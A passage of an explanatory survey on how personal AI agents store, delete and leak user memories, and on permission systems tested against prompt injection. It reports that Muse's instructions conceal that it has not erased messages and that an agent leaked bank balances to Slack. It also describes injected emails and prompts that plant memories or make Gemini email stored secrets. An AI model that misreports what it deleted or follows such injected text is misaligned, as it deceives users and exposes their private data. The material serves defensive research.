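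- **Gemini:** Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* says that memory is on by default so that responses are more relevant.

The case for opt-out memory is that it makes an assistant useful without any set-up. In OpenAI's example, a photographer asks which flash equipment to buy. ChatGPT gives a generic checklist without memory, but with memory it recommends a part that fits the camera the photographer has mentioned before. Few people would enter such details in advance. Frazier and Joseph add that an agent that asked permission to save each fact would soon tire its users, and many would start agreeing to everything, as they do with cookie notices.

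Forgetting can also be dangerous once an agent acts. Frazier and Joseph imagine a user who tells an agent to forget a peanut allergy, forgets having done so, and months later asks it to order lunch. The agent orders a spring roll that comes with peanut sauce.

The case for opt-in memory starts from the purpose for which someone shares information. Zaman and Hoque draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which it was shared. A person who mentions a medication to get a suitable appointment has agreed to its use for that appointment. If the agent saves the remark, it can influence unrelated tasks for years. Opt-in memory prevents this even if the user never thinks about memory.

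The 96% figure shows that users rarely choose what ChatGPT keeps, but it also suggests that a memory limited to explicit requests would be nearly empty. Only 25 of the 80 donors had ever asked for a memory update. Donors may have asked so rarely because ChatGPT was already saving things for them, so we can't tell from the figure what they would do under an opt-in system.

When an agent saves memories also matters. When Anthropic began saving them during chats instead of afterward, The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* objected that this removed a pause in which users might have decided an exchange wasn't worth keeping. An agent could restore that pause by asking one question at the end of a task, which would be far less tiresome than asking after every message.

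Different defaults for different kinds of information look more promising than a single default, since a stored diagnosis can do far more harm than a stored preference for mornings. Claude's setting treats sensitive topics separately, but one switch covers them all, so someone who wants it to remember an allergy also has to let it save their politics and religion. FENCE's separate categories would help, though even "health" is too broad for a user who wants an agent to know only about a peanut allergy. Letting people enter such facts themselves is more precise, and Gemini has offered this, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

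For personal agents, any such rule also has to cover what the agent reads. Claude now shares memory between chat and Cowork, its agent for longer tasks. Xu and colleagues argue that information from a document or connected account should pass the same check as information the user types. Otherwise, an agent that doesn't save the medication when its user mentions it could still save it from the pharmacy's next email.

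## Whether users can see, delete and contain what is remembered

To remove a remembered fact, a user has to be able to find it, and the deletion has to work. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested both steps on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and the companion chatbot Replika. All five held facts that their memory pages didn't show, and all five still produced some facts after the researchers had deleted everything they could.

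### Two invented people

The researchers invented two people and gave each 83 personal attributes, from a favourite food to a credit card number, an immigration status and a history of drug use. They chose rare but plausible values, so if a system later produced one, it had probably found it in the account's memory rather than guessed it. They used free accounts and left most settings at their defaults. A program typed the conversations into the ordinary websites, because the developer versions lack long-term memory. The researchers ran about 3,800 sessions in June and July 2026.

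Each invented person had about 13 conversations of 10 to 14 turns, on everyday tasks such as drafting an email or planning expenses. The attributes came up along the way, and the user never asked the system to remember anything. The researchers then looked for the attributes under three memory settings:

1. Chat history and persistent memory both stay in place.
2. The researchers delete the chat history but keep the persistent memory.
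3. They delete both and wait 48 hours.

In each setting, the researchers read the memory page, asked "What do you remember about me?", and then asked about each attribute separately. They also tried indirect prompts, such as a task that needed the attribute or an urgent request to complete a sentence like "my date of birth is". GPT-4.1 compared the replies with the true values.

### More in memory than on the memory page

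The table gives the results after ordinary conversation, with the chat history deleted. An attribute counts as stored if it appeared at least once on the memory page or in reply to a general or specific direct question. Replika's total is calculated from the average for all five systems.

| System | Stored | Shown on the memory page | Revealed by specific questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 71.1% |
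| Replika | 59.0% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 0% | 34.9% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 0% | 30.1% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 25.3% |

Specific questions revealed, on average, 21 percentage points more of the attributes than the memory page did, but the gap varied widely between assistants. Claude's page showed as many attributes as the questions revealed. Gemini and Copilot showed none, yet could answer questions about roughly a third of them. Claude stored the fewest attributes but kept every financial one, so a memory that holds little can still be harmful.

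Asking some products what they remembered revealed more than their pages did. Gemini mentioned 16.9% of the attributes and Copilot 18.1%, although their pages showed none, and Replika mentioned slightly more than its page showed. ChatGPT mentioned 31.3% and Claude 6.0%, both fewer than their pages showed. Answers to specific questions could also mislead. ChatGPT revealed 71.1% of the attributes at least once, but only 35.0% of its replies to specific questions contained the right value, so a single "no" is weak evidence that the system does not remember something. In one case Copilot said it did not have the user's birth date, then gave it in reply to an indirect prompt.

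These gaps matter because users can remove a single memory only if they can see it. To remove one that is missing from the page, they have to delete everything, and even that may not remove it.

### After deleting everything

Deleting everything reduced the leaks but did not end them. Jarin and colleagues define the leakage rate as the share of replies that contain the attribute asked about. After full deletion, the average rate across all their tests was 17.8% for ChatGPT, 15.4% for Replika, 10.4% for Copilot, 3.7% for Gemini and 2.1% for Claude. ChatGPT still brought up one persona's ulcerative colitis, a visa approval and an estrangement from parents.

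The next table compares the rates for specific questions before and after the researchers deleted the persistent memory. In the "pasted text" accounts, the attributes came from documents the user had pasted.

| System | Ordinary chat: before | After | Pasted text: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% |
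| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% |

Deleting Copilot's memory made almost no difference in one set of accounts and removed nearly everything in the other. A consistent flaw in the delete button would have affected both sets, so deletion may have failed or been slow on some accounts.

Gemini's results also suggest that deletion takes time. Its option to delete all memories was unavailable, so the researchers could only repeat the steps they had already used to delete the chat history. Leakage still fell, probably because the earlier deletion had finally taken effect. If so, 48 hours may have been too short for ChatGPT as well. *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's help pages, a memory summary can remain for 30 days after the user deletes the chat behind it. Some of ChatGPT's 17.8% may therefore be information that OpenAI was still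 due to remove. Repeating the questions after a month would show whether deletion was slow or had failed.

Replika tells users in *Can I delete my conversations* that they can't delete their whole message history without deleting their account. Its leakage figure may therefore show that users lack a control, rather than that a control failed.

### What an outside test can establish

Jarin and colleagues could see only what the systems wrote, and an audit like this can show that deletion failed but can't confirm that it worked. If ChatGPT names a rare illness after the user has deleted it, a copy has survived somewhere, though the reply doesn't show where. If ChatGPT doesn't name the illness, the model may still have the information but not output it, or the company may hold a copy that the model never receives.

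Inventing the users made the test possible, because the researchers knew every fact they had planted and exposed nobody's real secrets. But the two personas described a lifetime of crises in 13 conversations, so the 80.7% doesn't mean that ChatGPT keeps four-fifths of what an ordinary person tells it. Two personas also reveal little about how much results vary between users, and paid accounts may behave differently. Some of the findings are also out of date, because Anthropic introduced its default exclusions for health and other sensitive topics in August, just after the tests.

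The AI judge seems to be a smaller problem. Two people labelled 500 replies and agreed closely, and GPT-4.1 matched their final labels 99% of the time. Still, a 1% error rate could by itself produce a measured leakage rate of up to 1%, so Claude's 0.6% after ordinary chat may not reflect any real leaks. Judge error is less likely to explain its 5.0% after pasted text. Correct guesses could add a little to the rate for attributes with few possible values, such as gender, but they wouldn't account for a diagnosis as specific as ulcerative colitis.

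None of the five systems was a dot or Muse. The results for ChatGPT do bear on dots, which start with what ChatGPT remembers.

### Into memory by paste, out by email

For the pasted-text accounts, the first message was an email or document containing the persona's details and words such as "remember", and the next message asked for a summary or a rewrite. Copilot stored 65.1% of the attributes this way, up from 39.8% after ordinary conversation. The share rose from 31.3% to 47.0% for Claude, from 33.7% to 44.6% for Gemini and from 80.7% to 84.3% for ChatGPT, but fell for Replika. Claude stored no identifiers from ordinary conversation but stored half of them from pasted text, including phone numbers and legal names.

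The set-up may exaggerate the effect for some systems, because a message that contains only text saying "remember" looks much like a request to remember it. In a smaller trial with 12 attributes, the researchers put the task in the same message as the pasted text. ChatGPT and Claude stored as many attributes as before, but Copilot stored eight instead of eleven.

A personal agent opens its user's mail itself, so it can take in text that the user never pasted. If a forwarded note ends with "remember, the alarm code is 4471", the agent could store that as a lasting memory, even though nobody addressed the note to it. An attacker could exploit the same weakness. An ordinary prompt injection affects the task in which the agent reads it, but one that reaches persistent memory can return in later tasks, even after the user has deleted the email.

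The researchers then tested whether the agent's actions could leak memories. They could test only Gemini, because the others wouldn't send an email on their own. They counted a leak when an attribute appeared in the email that arrived but nowhere in the conversation that produced it, so memory was the only possible source. The leakage rate was 31.9%, and 59 of the 83 attributes leaked at least once, including a home address, a mother's maiden name and a miscarriage. Identifiers leaked much less often, at about 10%.

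The researchers wrote prompts to draw the attributes out, tested them on accounts full of those attributes, and present the result as a proof of concept, so it doesn't imply that a third of Gemini's everyday emails contain secrets. It shows that an attacker who controls the prompt doesn't need access to the memory store, since the agent will fetch the contents and send them.

Similar accidents happen without an attacker. WebWire's *Your AI agent remembers. Can you trust it?*, a press release about work by Mozilla and the Canadian research institute Mila, describes a technology executive who had a personal agent review his bank accounts every month. In its first report, the agent posted his balances and biggest expenses to his company's Slack chat.

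A filter on outgoing messages would help prevent some disclosures. Ordinary code can search a draft for a stored card number and block it every time, but it can't reliably recognise that "afternoons are difficult because of my tablets" refers to medication. It is safer to leave that remark out of the model's context when the agent writes to an employer, because the model then can't repeat it.

### Where the copies are

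If the user mentioned the medication to a dot or to Muse while booking the dentist, the remark may now exist in eight places, and a single delete button rarely deletes it from all of them.

| Copy | What deletion reaches |
|---|---|
| Raw conversation | Disappears from the screen at once, and from the company's systems later |
| Extracted note | Often needs a separate deletion, because it can outlast the chat |
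| Summary | Changes only when the system rewrites it |
| Search index | Should lose the entry along with the text, but only if the software updates both |
| Log | Follows its own retention period |
| Backup | Usually stays until the company overwrites it |
| Data sent to a connector | Stays with whoever received it |
| Model weights | Keep what they learned unless the company retrains or alters the model |

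Summaries are a particular problem for deletion because they repeat the information in different words. TokenFeed's *AI agents remember everything* describes an experiment in which researchers deleted the raw data but could still recover the information from summaries about 20% of the time.

In its privacy policy, which ConductAtlas quotes, OpenAI promises to remove deleted personal data within 30 days, except for data it needs for security, safety or legal reasons and content it has already separated from the account for use in training. Dots' users can also ask OpenAI to delete personal information, according to Grantham-Philips, but their rights depend on where they live. Someone who has only turned off memory sharing with ChatGPT would still need to make such a request.

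Meta lets Muse's users delete their message history and some other information. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) found from the agent's internal instructions that Muse also writes files about its user and the people the user mentions, updates them every hour, and analyses the day's conversations each night. Users can open these files and the session logs in a file browser and export a copy. This shows them more than most memory pages do, though TIME doubted that many users knew about the file browser.

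After removing names and other identifying details, Muse also sends Meta general lessons for improving the product, such as when its nudges are most persuasive. Removing these details helps protect users, but it makes deletion harder, because nobody can tell which lessons came from a user who asks for their data to be deleted.

Users can create further copies themselves by sharing conversations. *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* (Washenko, 2026) reports that researchers accessed 6,800 conversations that people had shared from Muse, some containing internal company documents, and that Meta suspended the sharing feature. Suspending the feature doesn't remove any copies people had already saved.

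Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are the hardest copy to deal with. Ordinary memories aren't stored in them, but if the company later trains on the conversation, the remark may influence millions of weights at once, and there is no record to remove. The dependable remedy is to retrain the model without the remark, which is far too expensive to do for each request. Researchers in machine unlearning look for cheaper methods, such as extra training that makes the model stop producing the information, but a model may stop giving the answer to one question and still give it to another. Jarin and colleagues quote draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, which accepts that erasure may be impossible without retraining or deleting the model. Refusing training before sharing anything is much more effective for users than asking for deletion afterwards.

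### What Muse's "Forget" does

The Mozilla and Mila press release also mentions an investigation which found that one personal agent's "Forget" hides messages from the user without erasing them. The release names neither the agent nor the publication. The investigation is probably TIME's 6 October article on Muse, but TIME reported instead that when a user asks Muse to forget something, the message in which they shared it may survive and may remain visible in the chat.

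Muse conceals the limitation rather than the message itself. Its instructions say not to mention that the original message may still be there, and "do not frame that as something Muse failed to erase". If the release does refer to TIME's article, it has this detail backwards. The difference matters because users can find and delete a visible message themselves, but wouldn't know to look for a hidden one.

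Muse could also relearn what it was asked to forget from a message that was not deleted. If the user mentions the medication at noon and at three asks Muse to forget it, the nightly analysis could find the noon message and write the note again. To prevent this, Muse would need to keep some record of what it must not relearn, and that record would have to refer to the medication.

Meta's documentation is clearer about chats with businesses that use its AI. Meta says the /reset-ai command deletes the current conversation for the user, for Meta and for the business. Users can see from this description whose copies are deleted, which they can't from the word "forget".

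### Traces in later replies

Even within one chat history, deleting the message that contains a fact often doesn't make an assistant forget it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives examples from three products. ChatGPT used a fact again right after being asked to forget it. Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories and told the user it wouldn't retain that fact, but then found it in the chat history. After a Gemini user deleted every message that mentioned Paris, the remaining replies still revealed where the user lived.

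In the dentist task, for example, the user mentions the medication in message 1, and the agent proposes ten o'clock in message 2, "before the drowsiness sets in". The user asks for a time for a driving lesson in message 3, and the agent suggests nine "for the same reason" in message 4. Deleting message 1 leaves hints about the medication in messages 2 and 4.

Ohrimenko's remedy is to delete everything the model wrote under the influence of the unwanted message. For a message m, the set to delete is

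Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′) for every reply m′ that had m in its context

The definition is recursive, so it includes indirect influence through any number of steps. If message 2 had message 1 in its context, and message 4 had message 2 but not message 1, then Dep(1) contains messages 1, 2 and 4. Message 3 stays because the user wrote it.

This rule is deliberately strict, so it deletes replies that may contain no trace of the medication. In a system that puts the whole history into every context, deleting the first message would remove every reply the agent wrote. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, therefore gives the model only the most relevant earlier messages and records which ones it used. She reports that DeLLM deletes a high share of the unwanted information while remaining useful.

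Her definition requires only that the model never receive the messages again, so a company could mark them as unavailable without erasing them from its disks. That would stop the agent from emailing the diagnosis to someone, but a thief who copied the server would still find it. Some software uses "forgetting" in an even weaker sense. In *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* (Franke, 2026), the agent replaces old tool results with short notes but deletes nothing, keeping the exact originals in an archive that it can reopen. This is a sensible way to save money. In one debugging case it cut the final context from about 912,000 tokens, the units of text a model processes, to about 232,000.

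### Making deletion checkable

A record of where each memory came from would help users as well as engineers. Microsoft already records memory updates by its workplace Copilot in the customer's audit logs. According to Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026), the goal is to trace a memory from its source to its effect on later interactions. Those logs are for an organisation's security staff, but a personal agent could show its user the same kind of history. For example, it could show that it saved the medication from a pharmacy's email in March, used it in two tasks and mentioned it in one message to the dentist. After a deletion, the user could see which copies were gone and which remained. The record would have to hold references and dates rather than the remembered information itself, or it would become another copy.

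Memory in ordinary files is easier to inspect. AAIF's *Agent memory* notes that people can read and edit such files directly, but that old decisions, duplicates and guesses pile up until nobody can trust the contents. It recommends keeping approved instructions, lasting information and temporary working notes separate. An agent could then clear the working notes after every task without deleting anything the user wants to keep.

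If memories had expiry dates, the agent would delete them by default. It could save a dentist's phone number until the day after the appointment, and anything it derived from that number would expire on the same day. By contrast, memories that only become less likely to be retrieved over time may stay on the disk indefinitely. However, someone has to choose each expiry date, and some memories, such as a record of a penicillin allergy, should never expire.

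With per-task memory, the agent keeps a separate store for each task and deletes it when the task ends. The agent could use the remark about the medication while arranging the appointment, but not when it later wrote to an employer, so this design contains a memory as well as deleting it. The user would have to repeat the preference for mornings next time, unless they chose to move it into lasting memory. If the agent emailed the practice about the medication, no memory setting would remove that email from the user's sent folder, where an agent with access to the mailbox could read it again.

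Encryption could make hard-to-find copies unreadable. If the system encrypts each task's store with a separate key, destroying every copy of that key makes the store unreadable, even in old backups. The encrypted version of Muse that Meta has promised could offer something similar for the whole virtual machine, but it was not yet available in October. Encryption wouldn't help with text the agent had already sent elsewhere.

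Mila and Mozilla have released two tools for comparing such designs. One is a standard form for developers to state what a memory system stores, where it keeps the data and what users can edit or delete. The other, HEAMS, tests memory systems for privacy, user control, security, performance and efficiency. The form makes developers' claims specific enough to test. A tester could, much as in *FORGETMENOT*, plant an invented fact, delete it, wait out the period the company has stated and look for it again. An auditor with access to the company's systems could go further than Jarin and colleagues and search the indexes, logs and backups directly for the planted fact.

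## How permissions are written, translated into rules and enforced

A remembered diagnosis does much less harm if the agent can't send it to anyone. Permissions are supposed to determine what the agent can send. Michael and Roesner divide the process into three steps: the user states a permission, the system turns it into an internal rule, and something checks the agent's actions against the rule. The permission works only if the rule is correct and the system reliably enforces it.

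The survey covers permissions that can differ between users. A company could instead give everyone the same rule, for example that agents may send passport details only to recognised airlines. That rule would be too strict for someone who books through a small travel agency and too loose for someone who never wants to share a passport number.

### What the user states

The table shows the forms a user's permission for the dentist appointment might take, and how many of the 21 surveyed systems use each one. One system offers two forms, so the counts add up to 22.

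| Form | What the user provides | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the request | "Book me a dentist appointment for next week" | 5 |
| Plain language | "Check when I'm free, email the practice, and leave my other mail alone" | 6 |
| Labels | "My request is trusted" | 3 |
| Fixed choices | Send mail: always, once or never | 5 |
| Structured rules | Allow sending mail if the recipient is the practice | 2 |
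| Code | A program that inspects each action | 1 |

Permissions in plain language take little effort to write but leave gaps. "Leave my other mail alone" doesn't settle whether the agent may open an old letter from the practice to find its address. Fixed choices are clearer, and phone users already know them, but a switch for sending mail can't limit the agent to one recipient. A structured rule can set that limit, though few people would want to write one before every errand. AgentSpec, the system that accepts code, can express any limit its user can program.

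### How the statement becomes a rule

In nine of the systems, the internal rule is exactly what the user chose or wrote, so nothing gets lost in translation. Two others convert the user's choices with ordinary code. In four, an AI model compiles the user's explicit instructions into rules, and in seven it predicts the rules from the request or its context. (Some systems support more than one method.)

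Compiling and predicting can go wrong in different ways. If the user wrote "email only the practice", the model has to find the right address. If the user wrote only "book me an appointment", it also has to guess that the task requires checking the calendar and sending one email, but not searching the mailbox. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) report in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that a language model that wrote rules for AgentSpec produced only 71% of those needed.

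Either method might produce the rules below. PRACTICE stands for the address in the user's contacts.

```
find_free_hours:
    allow if start >= 7 December and end <= 11 December

send_mail:
    allow if recipient == PRACTICE and attachments == none

any other call:
    block
```

### What checks the call

Ordinary code can now compare each tool call with the rules.

| Tool call | Result |
|---|---|
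| Send the practice "Is Tuesday at ten free?" | Allowed |
| Send a stranger the latest bank statement | Blocked, because of the recipient and the attachment |
| Search the mailbox for "insurance" | Blocked, because no rule allows this tool |
| Tell the practice that the user takes anxiety medication | Allowed |

The code would always block the bank statement, no matter how persuasive the injected email asking for it was. It would also always let the medication through, because the rules cover the recipient and attachments but not the meaning of the message.

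Twelve of the 21 systems use ordinary code to check actions. Three ask the user as the agent works, and people tend to stop reading such questions when there are many. Another three use an AI reviewer, which would check whether the proposed email fits the original request. It might detect that the practice doesn't need to know about the medication, but injected text might also mislead it into accepting that the practice needs a bank statement. In four more systems, an AI model writes the checking code. Michael and Roesner don't count these as deterministic, since the model may write different code next time or follow an injected instruction while writing it.

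*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which a designer can apply least privilege: the tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs a tool, the arguments in the call, the data the call returns, and the authority passed to a helper agent. The dentist rules limit tools and arguments. Other designs limit whole groups of operations or track data as it moves.

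### Rules on tools and arguments

Many developers build on frameworks that control which tools an agent has but not how it uses them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they don't authorise each tool call by default. Under that default, an agent with permission to send mail can send it to anyone.

Progent, a system by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), adds the missing check. Its rules look much like those for the dentist, but they can also forbid calls explicitly. When the agent proposes a call, Progent applies the "forbid" rules for that tool first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks the call if no rule matches. By default, it sends the agent the reason for the block so that the agent can try something else. Designers can have it stop the agent or prompt the user instead.

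A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside. But an agent often learns partway through a task that it needs another permission. If the practice confirms an appointment for Tuesday at ten, for example, the agent has to add it to the calendar, and no rule allows that yet. The language model can propose new rules, but by then it may have read a hostile email.

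Progent therefore compares the old and new rules before the new ones take effect. If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that the rules P allow, the new rules P′ apply automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An SMT solver, a program that works out whether any case can satisfy a set of logical conditions, checks whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones block. If they do, the change needs approval. Otherwise, it goes through automatically. Limiting the calendar search to Tuesday would not need approval, but letting the agent add the appointment or forward the bank statement would. The solver can show that both changes widen the agent's permissions, but not that the user wants only one of them.

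Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated banking, travel, office and Slack tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data the agent reads. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent, and the agent remained about as useful. On ASB, another benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests, Progent automatically approved every expansion of the rules, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every proposed expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of the rule changes were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few to review.

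The results are less informative about how well Progent protects privacy. For AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues allowed all "non-sensitive, read-only tools" in advance, and the benchmark counts successful attacks rather than unnecessary reading. An agent could therefore read more of the user's data than its task needed without lowering its score.

Other teams got less favourable results. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reran Progent on AgentDojo and reported that 3.8% of attacks succeeded and that the agent completed 60.8% of tasks when not under attack. *INFUSE* (2026) tested Progent on free-form computer commands instead of structured tool calls, and found that it cut usefulness by 64–75% on three of the four models with usefulness scores. Both studies adapted the software, so neither is a clean replication, but they suggest that the method depends on tools with clear names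 and separate arguments, such as calendar tools, which a command line doesn't provide.

Progent may also have had an advantage in benchmarks that it wouldn't have in someone's home. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) notes that Progent needs lists of allowed and blocked values, which its users derive by inspecting the agent's environment. A researcher can list every legitimate recipient in a simulated bank, but nobody knows everyone their agent may need to write to in the future.

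Some attacks can succeed even when the rules are correct. If a dishonest website persuades the agent to prefer one dental practice over another, every call the agent makes can still comply with the rules. Shi and colleagues consider such manipulation outside Progent's scope, and they left two attacks of this kind out of their tests. A tool can also do more than its name suggests. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) points out that a tool whose call passed every check can still read saved login keys and send them to an attacker when it runs.

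### The smallest set of account permissions

Progent's rules apply inside the agent's system, but the mailbox and calendar services have their own permissions. When a user connects an account, the service usually grants access through OAuth, a standard that lets an app act for someone without receiving their password. OAuth divides access into scopes, each of which permits a group of operations.

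*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of the same name that calculates which scopes an agent needs. The system first arranges a service's scopes in a hierarchy, placing one scope above another if it permits everything the other does and more. The names alone would be a poor guide to this order, because some Google Calendar scopes that sound narrow permit more kinds of operation than ones that sound broad.

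The agent then submits a plan listing the operations it intends to carry out. One might expect to find the best permissions by taking the narrowest scope for each operation, but services often offer several routes to the same operation. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of the 37 operations. MiniScope therefore treats the choice as an integer program, a type of optimisation problem in which some quantities have to be whole numbers. Let x_v be 1 if the agent gets scope v and 0 if it doesn't. The program is then:

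- Minimise the sum of cost(v) · x_v over all scopes v.
- For each operation in the plan, the sum of x_v over the scopes that cover it must be at least 1.
- Each x_v must be 0 or 1.

A scope covers an operation if it permits the operation directly or sits above a scope that does. Each scope is weighted by the number of operations it permits. The objective keeps access small, while the constraints ensure that the agent can carry out its whole plan.

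Suppose the dentist agent needs to look up free hours and add an appointment, and the calendar service offers three scopes. The figures are invented.

| Scope | Free hours | Add appointment | Operations permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | 3 |
| B | No | Yes | 3 |
| C | Yes | Yes | 4 |

The program minimises 3x_A + 3x_B + 4x_C, subject to x_A + x_C ≥ 1 for the free hours and x_B + x_C ≥ 1 for the appointment. Choosing the narrowest scope for each operation would give A and B, with a total of 6. Scope C covers both operations with a total of 4, so MiniScope would prompt the user to grant C.

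The user can allow a scope once, for the session or always, or refuse it. If the agent later needs more access, MiniScope keeps the existing scopes and calculates the smallest addition. The agent never receives the account's real login. It sends each call with a temporary token, and MiniScope checks the call before attaching the real login.

Language models are worse at this calculation. Commercial models that received the same plans and scope descriptions found the smallest set in 70–83% of cases, and open models did so in 20–34%. MiniScope added only 1–6% to the time a task took.

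Zhu and colleagues then compared the scopes that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with the scopes their advertised features needed. They found that six connectors requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested scopes that permitted 50 operations when 32 would have been enough, and the extra access allowed it to change and delete mail although ChatGPT offered only reading. Claude's Google Drive connector also requested too much access, through an optional scope. The companies may have changed these connectors since December 2025, but anyone can check a claim of least privilege in the same way, by counting the operations that the requested scopes permit and those that the features need.

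Zhu and colleagues report no attack success rate for MiniScope, so nobody can compare its security directly with Progent's. They measured its burden on users by simulating three months of Gmail requests with AI. The simulated users had to confirm 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were, but real people might behave differently.

MiniScope's main weakness is that it finds the smallest access for the agent's plan, which may not be the plan the user wanted. If an email with injected instructions has added "delete this message after replying" to the plan, the smallest sufficient set of permissions includes the right to delete. MiniScope would prompt the user for that right, and the user would have to notice that something was wrong. If the attack needs only scopes the user has already granted, MiniScope doesn't prompt the user at all. An agent with permission to write to the dentist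 could write to a stranger, because the scope covers sending mail to anyone.

The cost measure is also crude. It may count reading any message in a mailbox and changing the colour of a calendar as one operation each. Designers can choose other costs, but someone then has to decide how much worse it is to let an agent read a message than change a colour. The program also doesn't always settle which scopes are best, because two scopes can have the same cost but expose quite different things. A user might care a great deal which one the solver picks. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) observes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their solution is unique.

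### Labels that follow the data

Rules on recipients and scopes don't take into account where the text of a message came from. Information-flow control does. The software labels each piece of data and carries the labels over to anything the agent makes from it. FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, uses two kinds of label:

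- Integrity: whether the data comes from a trusted source. If the agent combines trusted and untrusted data, the result is untrusted.
- Confidentiality: who may read the data. If it combines x and y, the people who may read the result are readers(x) ∩ readers(y), meaning only those who may read both.

Before a tool call, ordinary code can check these labels in two ways. An integrity rule allows the call only if nothing untrusted influenced it. A confidentiality rule allows an outgoing message only if every recipient has permission to read everything in it.

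In the dentist example, the bank statement has one permitted reader, the user, so the confidentiality rule stops the agent from sending it to a stranger. The medication note has the same label, so the agent can't send it to the practice either. But the calendar is also private. A message proposing Tuesday at ten contains information from it, so the rule would block that message too, unless the user first agreed to share those hours.

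A looser version allows an outgoing message that satisfies either rule. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses this version in its tests. The agent may propose Tuesday at ten, provided that nothing untrusted has influenced its decision to write. This form of information-flow control can stop a stranger's email from extracting the diagnosis, but it doesn't stop the agent from deciding by itself to disclose the diagnosis or mention the medication.

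The practice's reply creates another difficulty. It comes from outside, so once the planning model has read it, everything the model does next is untrusted, including adding the appointment to the calendar. FIDES can avoid this as follows:

1. The software stores the reply under a name such as "reply_1" and shows the planning model only the name.
2. The planning model asks a second model, which has no tools, whether the practice offers Tuesday, Thursday or neither.
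3. The second model reads the reply and may return only one of these three answers.
4. The planning model uses the answer to fill in the calendar.

A hidden instruction to forward a bank statement could make the second model return the wrong day, but that model can't send the statement or pass the instruction on. The answer is still untrusted, so the designer has to decide whether a choice among three days is safe enough to act on. Costa and colleagues describe these restricted answers but didn't include them in their experiments.

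On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark misjudged. With the label checks on, none succeeded. The next table shows the loss in usefulness, measured by the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking. All the agents used GPT-4o.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
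| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The simple average of the four areas falls from 84% for the basic agent without checks to 50% for FIDES. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, handled the stored data better and completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Current models would probably do better still, but some of the loss is deliberate. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks the resulting payment because it cannot distinguish a request to pay the bill in a file from an attack through that file.

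CaMeL, a related design from 2025, is stricter. *PACE* (2026) explains that CaMeL derives a plan from the user's request, and according to Kolluri and colleagues, that plan can't depend on what the agent finds along the way. Such an agent could ask the practice for an appointment, but it couldn't decide to try another practice after reading that the first had closed. In the *SecureClaw* rerun, no attack on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29.9% of tasks when there was no attack, half as many as Progent. *INFUSE* found that a CaMeL-style control barely changed how often attacks through computer commands succeeded. As with Progent, that result applies to an adaptation, not the original.

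Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons exaggerate how much the checks reduce an agent's usefulness. Researchers usually count a blocked action as a failure and compare the result with an undefended agent that may do anything. A real product would ask the user before risky actions, so a fairer measure is how many tasks an agent can finish without asking. By this measure, the checks make the agent more independent. With the model o3-mini, an agent that sought approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks without asking, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Kolluri and colleagues' own system, PRUDENTIA, which gives the planning model information about the labels in advance.

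PRUDENTIA can also prompt the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If a friend emails a list of ten errands, the user can vouch for the email once and the agent can do all ten. That is convenient, but the user would also be vouching for any instruction hidden in the email.

All of this depends on correct labels. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. In an ordinary mailbox, nobody knows in advance where the attacks will be. Labels also don't prevent every leak. An outsider who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, might guess some of what it read. An email can still cause the second model to write a misleading summary, as long as the summary doesn't break a rule.

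### Ordinary code or an AI reviewer?

Wang and colleagues make a strong case against relying on AI reviewers. A reviewer has to judge an action against the user's request, but people rarely say everything that matters. "Book me a dentist appointment" doesn't reveal whether the user minds if the practice learns about their medication, and a better model would still lack that information. An attacker may also be able to fool the reviewer with the same text that fooled the agent. Kolluri and colleagues cite an experiment in which attacks succeeded 100% of the time against a combination of two defences that train models to ignore injected instructions.

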